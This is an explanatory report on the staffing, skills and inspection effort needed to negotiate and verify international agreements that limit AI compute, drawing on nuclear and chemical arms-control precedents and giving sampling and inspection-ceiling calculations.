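# Staffing and expertise for negotiating and verifying international agreements on AI compute

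## What would states have to agree and check under a limit on AI compute?

Under an agreement to limit AI compute, states promise to keep the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems below a stated level, and allow others to check that they do. People count compute in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Most of the compute that matters sits in data centres, large buildings full of servers with heavy-duty power and cooling. The servers hold AI chips, which are processors designed for the calculations of machine learning. Writers on the subject usually count chips of any make in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. A training run is one continuous computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. Inference is running the finished model, to answer questions or write code. Most AI chips can do both, so it is hard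 to forbid one and permit the other.

No international agreement limiting AI compute was in force in early December 2026, and neither the United States nor China had accepted a limit. In September the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but they did not commit to slowing development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). On 20 November President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026), but neither government had given details of their content or timing.

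### Why chips are the thing to limit

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, summarizes the case for limiting compute rather than data or algorithms. Training the most capable models takes a great deal of compute, and the amount roughly doubled every six months over a decade. Inspectors can count chips because each is a physical object in one place at a time, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. Few firms make advanced chips, and according to the board, Taiwan's TSMC alone makes about 90% of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that one firm, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits.

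The weakness of limiting compute is that it measures only what went into a model, while governments worry about what the model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, acknowledges in the *Summary* of its verification research that training compute is a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. Inspecting models directly is a worse option for now because, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, nobody can yet look inside a frontier model and reliably prove its properties to another party.

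Verification is the process by which one party gains evidence that another is keeping an agreement. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that it should be very likely to detect a violation, and should do so before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. A state can gather some of the evidence from outside and without permission, using satellites or signals intelligence, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means. Gathering the rest requires either the host state (the state being inspected) to admit inspectors to its sites or chip-makers to build reporting functions into the hardware.

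### Three kinds of limit

A FLOP threshold caps the number of operations in a single training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². A single H100 chip at its rated speed, 989 trillion operations a second, would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The limit is still low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. The drafters work at MIRI and want a halt, so they set the limit low on purpose, and they describe their figures as guesses.

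Under such a threshold, a state has to declare each training run, including at least its planned size, site, chips and dates. In the version that the UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines, a developer notifies its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips confirms the notification before it grants access. Training runs are hard to check afterwards because a finished run leaves no visible change in the room where it took place.

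States would also have to agree on what counts as one training run. Scher and colleagues include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large experimental searches that update a model's parameters. They add a separate, tighter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of models that exist when the agreement starts. They would count either the half-precision equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot lower the figure by choosing a different number format.

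A cap on chips or data-centre size limits hardware regardless of its use. The same draft bars any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Under this kind of cap, a state declares the number, type, location and ownership of chips. The cap also helps enforce the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold, because 16 H100s running at full capacity would need two years to perform that many operations. It helps much less with the lower threshold of 10²², where monitoring is supposed to begin, because the same chips would reach it in a little over a week.

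Other proposals set these thresholds at very different levels. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four give specific numbers: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The H100 figures in the table are conversions based on the chip's rated speed.

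| Proposal | Training runs forbidden above | Clusters forbidden above | Licensing or monitoring starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | no figure | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1,000 H100s |

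The size threshold that states choose determines how many data centres must be checked. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, whose 2023 estimate Koopmanschap and Barten use, put the number drawing more than 10 megawatts, roughly the draw of 10,000 H100s, at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. They estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s. Most of these do ordinary computing and would only need to be ruled out, though that would also take work.

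The remaining kind of limit is a ban on certain uses. A state keeps its declared chips but promises not to use them for particular purposes, typically large-scale training, though it can still run inference. It must declare its workloads, meaning what each set of chips has been computing, and keep logs that others can audit. Wasil and colleagues note that an agreement might also restrict the data or algorithms used in a training run. This is the hardest of the three promises to check, because the evidence lies in the computation itself and the host state will usually regard the code, data and model as secret. MIRI therefore proposes looking for outward signs, such as power draw and network traffic, but admits that determined cheats may learn to disguise them.

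### One agreement from draft to revision

Most of this literature concerns instruments and rules. Koopmanschap and Barten say they leave aside who would operate the control regime and how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Most of what they leave out is work that people would have to do, which is easiest to see by following one agreement through its life. In the example used here, two states sign a treaty with the numbers in the MIRI draft, and one of them owns a data centre with 10,000 H100s.

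Diplomats and treaty lawyers do the drafting, but many of the clauses depend on engineering. The MIRI drafters leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex and acknowledge that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They use total computing capacity instead, which requires defining when separate machines count as one cluster. Their definition includes a data rate of 25 gigabits per second between servers. Negotiators need someone who can tell whether that figure would cover a supercomputer but exclude an office's computers. They also need someone to notice that developers can rent capacity in another country, and to settle which state declares it. Drafting continues after signature. Scher and colleagues point out that under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country worked out the details of inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency, outside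 the treaty text.

The next step is the declaration, a state's formal statement of its chips, sites or training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to enter the regime this way. For the imagined data centre, company engineers compile an inventory, and officials in a national authority check it, reconcile it with purchase records and pass it on. Security officials will want to read it first, because it will inform rivals and the UN board warns that location or capacity alone can reveal strategically sensitive information.

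Inspectors then make a baseline count, which is the starting figure for all later checks. This is fairly simple at a declared site, where they walk the halls, count the chips and examine them for tampering. MIRI thinks that teams could begin almost immediately with present technology, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaties. Finding undeclared sites falls to intelligence analysts, customs officers and police. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but that doesn't show where the chips are, and its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that tracing might in the end leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as the imagined data centre would hold. They also find that satellites pick out most sites of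 10,000 H100-equivalents or more but do much worse with smaller ones. That threshold comes from one open analysis, and intelligence services may well do better.

Routine inspections have to check how the chips are being used as well as whether they are still there. At half their rated speed, the 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 56 hours. An inspector who visited once a month could find every chip in place and not know that the run had happened. This is why Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing physical access at first. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include tamper-proof cameras, four include checks from outside the chip, such as power and network measurements, and three include re-running declared work. This stage needs inspectors on site, technicians who keep the instruments reliable, and analysts who can read a log and tell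 training from inference. A separate group has to track new chips from the factory to their intended sites.

Discrepancies will eventually appear. For example, forty chips may be missing that the operator says failed and were scrapped, or power records may show three days of what looks like training but the operator says was heavy inference. Technical staff have to judge how strong the evidence is before politicians decide how to respond. The MIRI draft gives the technical work to a Coalition Technical Body and the decisions to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to check a suspicion, and its proactive decisions need consensus. On a plain reading, an accused government on the council could therefore hold up the visit. Each government would also rely on its own experts to assess the evidence,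 so states would need national technical staff as well as an international one.

Lastly, states would have to revise the limits, and soon. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of given ability fall by about a factor of three each year. If that rate held, a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would fit under the 10²⁴ ceiling after roughly fifteen months. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, and inspectors might have very little warning of another advance that large. The drafters propose restricting research on better algorithms as well, which they call controversial. Under an agreement that limits compute alone, states would instead have to keep lowering the limits. Researchers must measure how much more capable a model the old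 threshold now allows, negotiators must agree on a new one, and national authorities must then find and declare all the smaller clusters that it covers.

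## What skills does each verification task require?

The inspectors in that example would count hardware, audit shipping records, interpret computer logs and question employees, which requires people from quite different professions. Three technical reports describe most of the work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrate on finding AI chips and on showing that known chips are not being used in a large training run. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues ask which AI agreements states could verify. They conclude that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be with about five years of serious effort.

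In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that record physical signals such as power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend each layer to work even if the others fail. The first three layers require engineers, and the rest mostly require investigators.

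### Counting chips and following them from the factory

Inspectors start from a list of what a facility holds. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) models this list on the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear facility reports the type, quantity, form and location of all its material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A data centre's list would cover chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment.

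In the imagined data centre, the 10,000 H100s sit in 1,250 servers. An inspector asks a technician to pull out a server, reads the serial number on each board, looks for broken seals or replaced parts, and attaches a new seal. Software can report serial numbers much faster, but the operator controls the software. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a random sample, and a statistician can work out its size in advance. If the operator had swapped 40 of the chips for dummies, inspectors would need to examine about 720 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. On site, inspectors mostly have to judge what is normal. Chips fail and technicians replace them, so a mismatch between the list and the rack is usually innocent, and inspectors have to know what honest repair paperwork looks like. Data-centre technicians have this knowledge, and nuclear inspectors are used to counting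 and sealing.

Baker and colleagues also suggest adopting the IAEA's practice of visiting a facility during construction to look for hidden rooms. This work requires someone who can read building plans and wiring diagrams.

Chain of custody is an unbroken record of where each chip has been, starting at the factory. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. A chip then goes to a packaging plant, a server maker, perhaps a distributor, a data centre and eventually a scrapyard. At each handover the sender and receiver record serial numbers, and auditors trace a random sample of chips through every step. Baker and colleagues propose tracing each sampled chip until it is destroyed, because a state could otherwise declare working chips broken and keep them.

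The auditor needs some knowledge of chip manufacture, because every factory throws away defective chips. If a plant reports that 30% of a batch failed testing, it may have a bad process or it may be diverting chips, and someone who has worked in chip production can guess much better which it is. Once the chips leave the factory, most of the job is customs work. Wasil and colleagues point to the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

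### Looking for undeclared sites

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because a covert training run could use many small sites and a hidden data centre may be hard to find. States would still search for data centres, using their own satellites and records.

Imagery analysts search for cooling units, power lines and, in infrared, waste heat. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, or can always distinguish them from other industrial buildings. Wasil and colleagues point out that a site's energy use gives a rough idea of how much computing it does, so power engineers can help, but they have to know how much of the electricity goes to cooling and other equipment. Customs analysts look for imports of chips that exceed what the declared sites need, and financial investigators look for large hardware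 purchases by companies with no obvious use for them.

This task requires analysts to combine weak clues. A warehouse with large cooling units could be a cold store. If it also drew 12 megawatts day and night, and its owner had bought transformers through a company with no other business, an analyst might recommend a visit.

Krawec describes how the IAEA organises this kind of analysis. A database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Each analyst covers several countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding entries, which feed into an annual review of each state. An AI inspectorate could copy this method, and Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar public database without waiting for a treaty. The search would be harder for AI, because nuclear analysts look for fairly rare materials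 and equipment, whereas servers are ordinary commercial goods.

### Checking what the chips computed

Harack and colleagues expect outside observation to show the broad outline of a state's activities, such as its investment in compute and power. It reveals little about the computations themselves, so inspectors need workload verification to check those.

Baker and colleagues sketch how inspectors could use a **network tap**, a device that copies data passing along a cable. Technicians install taps on the links between servers while both sides watch, and check that no other cable or radio link lets data bypass them. The taps save random samples of the traffic, including any kernels they can detect, the small programs that tell a chip what to calculate. They can't save everything because a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. If the operator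 encrypts the traffic, it has to share the keys with the secured computers that do the analysis. Analysts re-run a few kernels to confirm that they do what the operator claims. They then compare the samples with the declared job, either by predicting from the declared code what the traffic should contain or by reconstructing the code from the traffic.

Baker and colleagues call that comparison an unsolved problem. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but those links carry roughly ten times as much data and use proprietary designs. A network technician can install a tap, but interpreting its output requires someone who has written software that splits one model across thousands of chips and who can reverse-engineer a program whose author may want to mislead.

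**Repeated computation** tests whether a declared job happened. During training, the operator saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points, along with the code and data used between them. It can give inspectors a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the file later. The inspectors pick random pairs of consecutive checkpoints. In a secured cluster, they start from the earlier checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they get the later one. For inference, they re-run a random sample of prompts. In both cases, only the result of the check has to leave the building.

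Rerunning a computation may not reproduce its results exactly, because chips round numbers and can add them in a different order each time, so somebody has to decide whether a difference is innocent. In some experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, this noise was small compared with the signs of cheating, but researchers have run few such tests. An operator might also invent a record of a run that never took place, so inspectors look for features of real training, such as the model's memory, which should be best for the data it saw most recently. An engineer who has trained large models would probably notice a strange record, but an inspector who had learned only the procedure would have to accept whatever the software reported.

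Repeated computation cannot show that the operator did nothing else. For that, inspectors do **compute accounting**. They use power meters to establish how many chip-hours the site worked, and compare the total with the chip-hours that the declared jobs should have taken:

*chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per chip-hour × utilisation)*

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves on a given job. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, and training commonly reaches about 50%. A small error in estimating it can hide a forbidden run. In the imagined data centre, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes 56 hours, about 8% of a 30-day month. If the operator's engineers reach 50% on their declared work and the inspector assumes 46%, the inspector will believe that work filled the whole month, when it left enough time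 for the forbidden run. Baker and colleagues are concerned with larger violations, in which thousands of chips work for several months, and they recommend sensors of this kind only where fairly wide margins of error are acceptable. Performance engineers at AI companies, whose job is to raise utilisation, are best able to estimate it.

Inspectors can also use a power sensor to learn what permitted work looks like on a particular chip, and investigate when the signal changes. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip running a very small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so someone would have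 to design a way to combine their alarms.

Kimpson's method depends on the reference recording that the inspector makes at the start. When he left idle time out of the recording, the monitor stayed in alarm for nearly all the time the chip was idle, which is easy to notice. A recording that secretly contained training was worse, because the monitor could then miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work. An inspector therefore has to know every kind of work the site does, supervise the recording, and run a positive control by feeding the monitor known training. In one faulty set-up the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the known training, while a working monitor flagged all of it. Laboratory scientists are used to running positive controls, but this one did not expose every kind of bad recording.

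### Interviewing staff and handling whistleblowers

Hiding a large violation depends on many people keeping quiet, because hundreds work on a large AI model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the builders, maintenance staff and suppliers who would know about a hidden site.

In the arrangement Baker and colleagues propose, the company regularly sends relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifier controls. All visits last the same amount of time, so nobody can tell who had something to report. Employees read the company's declarations about their own work on a screen that neither the company's representative nor the verifier can see, and then tell the verifier whether the declarations are accurate. To protect trade secrets, the two sides agree in advance what the verifier may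 ask.

The interviewer must know enough about AI to notice when someone who claims to run a cluster can't explain how its jobs are scheduled. Baker and colleagues suggest testing people's knowledge this way to catch impostors. The interviewer also needs an investigator's ordinary skills, such as asking open questions and noticing when two people have memorized the same answer. Even skilled interviewing may fail against a small, loyal and closely watched team.

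Whistleblowing also needs people who can sort good tips from bad ones, because rewards attract false claims. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues cite a case against the bank Merrill Lynch in which three informants received $83 million. An AI inspectorate could learn from the commission how to run a tip line, but protecting informants would be much harder, because people who report a secret national project are accusing the state they would normally turn to for help.

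### Securing the equipment against both sides

The host will suspect that a network tap is a spying device, and the verifier will suspect that the host has tampered with it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, published design. The host scans the devices, takes a random sample apart and limits what they can transmit. The verifier uses suppliers it trusts, puts the devices in enclosures that show whether they have been opened, and inspects some of them regularly.

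The cluster for repeating computations raises the same problem on a larger scale. Harack and colleagues call this cluster a mutually verified data centre and consider it one of the two main things to build, along with verification hardware for ordinary data centres. Baker and colleagues describe something like a room within a room, where the verifier supplies and guards the computers in the inner room, while the host controls the outer room, blocks radio signals and checks people as they leave.

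Checking a chip against its design requires hardware-security researchers, who strip the chip layer by layer and scan its circuits. Certification is a poor substitute for their work. Baker and colleagues recall that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Hardware-security researchers would also assess the security features inside AI chips. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around these features unless much more work goes into them.

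Even experienced specialists would have to adjust. Several specialists interviewed by Baker and colleagues said the problem differed from their usual one. A company normally trusts at least its chip supplier or cloud provider, but here the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user might all be deceiving the inspector on their government's orders.

The table brings these tasks together. Its lists of employers and its answers about training are estimates based on what each job involves.

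| Task | Main skills | Who employs such people now | Could a generalist inspector learn it in months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, checking serial numbers and seals | Server hardware, sampling, signs of tampering | Cloud companies, server makers, nuclear inspectorates | Yes |
| Chain of custody | Inventory audit, customs, chip production | Chip-makers, audit firms, customs and export-control agencies | Yes for records, no for judging factory losses |
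| Finding undeclared sites | Imagery, power, trade and financial analysis | Intelligence agencies, satellite firms, utilities, financial regulators | Only the routine collection of data |
| Network taps | Network engineering, distributed training, reverse engineering | Cloud companies, AI companies, security firms | Installation yes, interpretation no |
| Repeated computation | Training large models, numerical analysis | AI companies, universities, supercomputing centres | The procedure yes, judging a mismatch no |
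| Power sensors and compute accounting | Electrical measurement, performance engineering | Measurement laboratories, AI companies, chip-makers | Taking readings yes, interpretation no |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Investigative interviewing, basic AI engineering | Regulators, police, audit firms | Yes, with an AI engineer present |
| Securing the equipment | Hardware security, counter-intelligence | Security laboratories, chip-makers, intelligence agencies | No |

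### Telling forbidden training from permitted work

In the imagined data centre, the operator said that three days of apparent training were heavy inference. To check this, an analyst can start with how the two differ. In inference, the chips pass data forward through the model to produce an answer. In training, they also work backwards through the model to calculate how each of its numbers should change, and then update those numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this final step, the optimiser update, produces a recognisable pattern in a chip's power draw. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 unrelated workloads. Their software separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. They have not yet shown that it works on other hardware,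 and when they disguised the training, one of four disguises cut detection to between 48% and 88% until they added a special rule.

Other measurements are less conclusive. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), five workloads that involved no training all registered as training, including one that consisted of inference requests arriving at regular intervals. An operator who denies training may therefore well be telling the truth, even when the power data suggests otherwise.

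The analyst could look at the network next, because chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates, while text inference needs much less traffic between distant chips. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128, with connections between groups that are fast enough for text inference but too slow for sharing training updates. A network engineer could then check these limits by inspecting cables and switches, without seeing any code. The limits might hinder permitted work with images or video, and could stop working if developers found ways to train with less communication.

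Even if the analyst proves that the chips were training, the operator may have done nothing wrong, because the MIRI draft permits approved training up to 10²⁴ operations. An hour of a permitted run can look just like an hour of a forbidden one, so an inspector has to work out which jobs belong to the same run and total their operations. Suppose a laboratory declares forty experiments of 5 × 10²² operations each. Each is well below the ceiling if they are unrelated, but if each one continues from the model that the previous one produced, they form a single run of twice the limit. The power readings could be the same in both cases, so the inspector has to see which files each job loaded, read the research plan, and decide whether the laboratory's explanation would make sense to someone who trains models.

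The signs also change as training methods change, so someone who left AI research three years earlier could misread what the instruments show. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. Much of the computing can go into making the attempts, which for the chip is the same work as inference. Reinforcement learning also weakens one of the safeguards for repeated computation. Baker and colleagues want operators to put training data in a verifiably random order, which makes a record hard to fake, but here the data does not exist until the model produces it. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case an inspector at one site would see only part of a run. Scher and Thiergart expect more of the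 danger to come from later training and from inference, so a future agreement might restrict inference, which today is the innocent explanation for what inspectors see.

Detecting a banned chemical is simpler than detecting a banned training run. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons put a sample through an instrument that separates its ingredients and breaks the molecules into fragments. They then compare the masses of the fragments with a library of known substances. Sarin gives the same pattern now as it did thirty years ago, its breakdown products can stay in the soil for years, and two laboratories can test parts of the same sample. A training run leaves no such residue, and a library of its signatures would soon be out of date. Chemical inspectors sometimes have to ask about purpose too, because the Chemical Weapons Convention also bans using common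 chemicals such as chlorine as weapons. In those cases, they have to ask how much of the chemical a plant holds and what it is for. AI inspectors would have to ask about purpose in most of their difficult cases.

### Law, languages and evidence

Engineers will also need colleagues with skills that have little to do with AI, such as translation and interpreting. Repair records, logs, code comments and interviews may be in Chinese or English. An interpreter who doesn't know that a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model can ruin an interview, and one who works for the host can deliberately mistranslate.

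Someone on the team has to know the treaty well enough to say what inspectors may ask for, because inspectors who go beyond their mandate give the host an excuse to dismiss their findings. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define a host's refusal to open a room as a procedural violation, even when nobody can prove what was inside.

Arms-control inspectors use the term managed access for negotiated limits on what they may see. Operators of a chemical plant might cover its control panels, or let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random. This works less well in a data centre, because the trade secrets and the evidence are often the same files. The team leader has to find a question that can be settled with a yes or no, and recognise when a restriction would make the check worthless. The leader may have to do this on the spot, with the company's lawyers in the room.

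Inspectors can use a log to support an accusation only if they can show that nobody has altered it. They would copy it in front of the host, calculate its hash, have both sides sign for it and leave a sealed duplicate behind. Digital-forensics staff in police forces and audit firms do this routinely. Baker and colleagues also recommend the IAEA's practice of reading instruments on site, under the owner's supervision.

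The findings then go to ministers, who may take 97% accuracy to mean that a flagged job is 97% certain to be forbidden training. If one job in a hundred is forbidden training, and the software is wrong 3% of the time in each direction, about three in four of the jobs it flags will be legitimate. Whoever writes the report has to explain this, separate measurements from inferences, and present the operator's explanation fairly, without revealing the secrets that the inspectors saw.

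## How many inspectors would a compute agreement need?

A few hundred inspectors could probably verify an agreement covering 200 large data centres, about as many as the IAEA uses to check nuclear sites in 190 states. Thousands could be needed if the agreement also covered sites with as few as a hundred chips. Nobody has run a compute inspectorate, so anyone estimating these numbers has to start with the working rates of nuclear and chemical inspectors and guess how much longer it would take to inspect a data centre.

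### The size of existing inspectorates

The IAEA deploys a core group of more than 275 inspectors. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, including ordinary inspections and checks that a plant matches its declared design. The IAEA counted over 1,300 sites in 2024, and the number has since passed 1,400, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian press report on the agency's statement for 2025.

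The usual unit of inspection effort is the person-day, one inspector working at a site for one day. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. That is about 51 days a year for each inspector, 11 for each site and fewer than 5 for each verification, so a typical visit might be two people for two days. These averages are rough because the figures come from different years, and the effort differs greatly between a small research reactor and a plant that reprocesses spent fuel. Fifty-one days a year is low, presumably because inspectors spend much of the rest of the year travelling, preparing and writing up their findings.

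The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is smaller. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 Uppsala University analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts its inspectorate at about 100 people. The OPCW planned 200 inspections of industrial plants in 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. The OPCW (2025) reported in July that 11 new inspectors, about a tenth of the inspectorate, had completed their training.

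Keeping inspectors on site permanently takes far more people. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. They watched every truck leaving the gate to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Thirty people on site all year amount to 10,950 person-days, more than three-quarters of the field time that IAEA inspectors spend at all their sites combined. The method suited a missile factory because missiles are large and have to leave through the gate. A similar team at a data centre could make sure that no chips left, but watching the gate wouldn't reveal forbidden training inside.

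### Who does the inspecting

Inspectors can work for a government or for an international body, and that affects who has to find them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The two states inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral cases, and an organisation supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. An organisation supplied them in 47.4% of the multilateral cases. Sometimes the treaty created that organisation, as with the OPCW, and sometimes states gave the job to an existing one.

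Their explanation is mainly about coordination. If ten states all inspect one another, they have to organise 90 sets of visits, whereas a single secretariat needs ten. An accused state also finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. They therefore recommend a new organisation modelled on the OPCW for an AI treaty with many members, rather than extra duties for the IAEA.

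The sample is small. The percentages fit a split of 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral mechanisms, so the 47.4% would be 18 cases, several of which may come from the same treaty. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use an organisation's inspectors, so the record doesn't rule out a handful of states inspecting each other.

If the United States and China signed alone, the precedents suggest an arrangement something like the one at Votkinsk. Each country would need inspectors for the other's sites and separate staff at home to receive and monitor the foreign teams. Neither could fill gaps with Dutch or Korean engineers as easily as an international body could. Both would also keep their intelligence analysts, who are not included in any inspectorate's headcount. All ten clauses in the Uppsala dataset that protect national technical means from interference come from bilateral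 treaties.

### Fixing inspection effort by formula

Negotiators can write the amount of inspection into the treaty. The best-known example is paragraph 80 of the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for the agreements that states sign with the agency under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints it in its current briefing book. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the ceiling on routine inspection is:

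*maximum person-days per year = 30 × √E*

E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, measured in effective kilograms. For plutonium, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms, and for uranium they depend on how enriched it is. If a plant processes 900 kilograms of plutonium a year, the square root of E is 30, so inspectors may spend up to 30 × 30 = 900 person-days there that year. At 51 field days each, that would occupy about 18 inspectors. If the plant grew to four times the size, the ceiling would only double, to 1,800 person-days.

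Other facilities have lower ceilings. The ceiling for a reactor or a sealed store is one-sixth of a person-year, or 50 person-days if a person-year is 300 working days. A plant with less sensitive material gets a third of a person-year plus 0.4 person-days for every effective kilogram. The agency may make only one routine inspection a year at a facility with less than five effective kilograms. The ceiling for sensitive plants is always at least one and a half person-years, so that the square-root formula doesn't leave a small plutonium plant with hardly any inspection.

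All of these figures are upper limits, which protect the host. Paragraph 78 requires the agency to keep inspections to the minimum that still works. The amount of inspection depends partly on how good the state's own accounting is and whether the material comes as loose powder or as separate items. Chips are separate items, which would reduce the inspection they need.

A compute agreement could use the same approach, counting chips instead of kilograms. A threshold such as the MIRI draft's 16 H100s determines which sites are subject to inspection, but not how many days inspectors may spend at each. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest routine visits to the largest facilities and further visits when monitoring shows something odd, but leave the staffing of such an organisation to future work. As an illustration, a rule could allow 1.2 × √C person-days a year at a site with C chips. The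 imagined data centre with 10,000 H100s would get 120 person-days, enough for four five-day visits by a team of six. A site with 100,000 chips would get about 380.

Because the allowance for each building grows with the square root of the number of chips, splitting the same chips among more buildings raises the total. If the operator moved those 10,000 chips into 100 buildings with 100 chips each, every building would have an allowance of 12 person-days, and the total would rise from 120 to 1,200. The increase is reasonable because scattered chips are harder to watch, and it gives states a reason to keep their chips together. Whether 120 or 380 person-days would be enough to catch a violation depends on how many chips the inspectors have to examine.

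### How many chips to examine

Suppose a site declares N chips, and d of them are missing or have been swapped for dummies. The inspectors draw n serial numbers at random from the site's list and go to look at those chips. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of turning up in the sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N. All of them escape with a chance of about (1 − n/N)^d. The inspectors want a certain detection probability, P, which here means the chance of coming across at least one missing chip. They set the chance that all d escape equal to 1 − P and solve for n:

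*n = N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/d))*

This is the calculation behind the 720 chips that inspectors would have to examine to catch 40 dummies among 10,000. For a site with 100,000 chips and a detection probability of 95%, it gives the following:

| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Chips to examine | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 299 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 2,950 | 3% |
| 10 | about 25,900 | 26% |
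| 1 | 95,000 | 95% |

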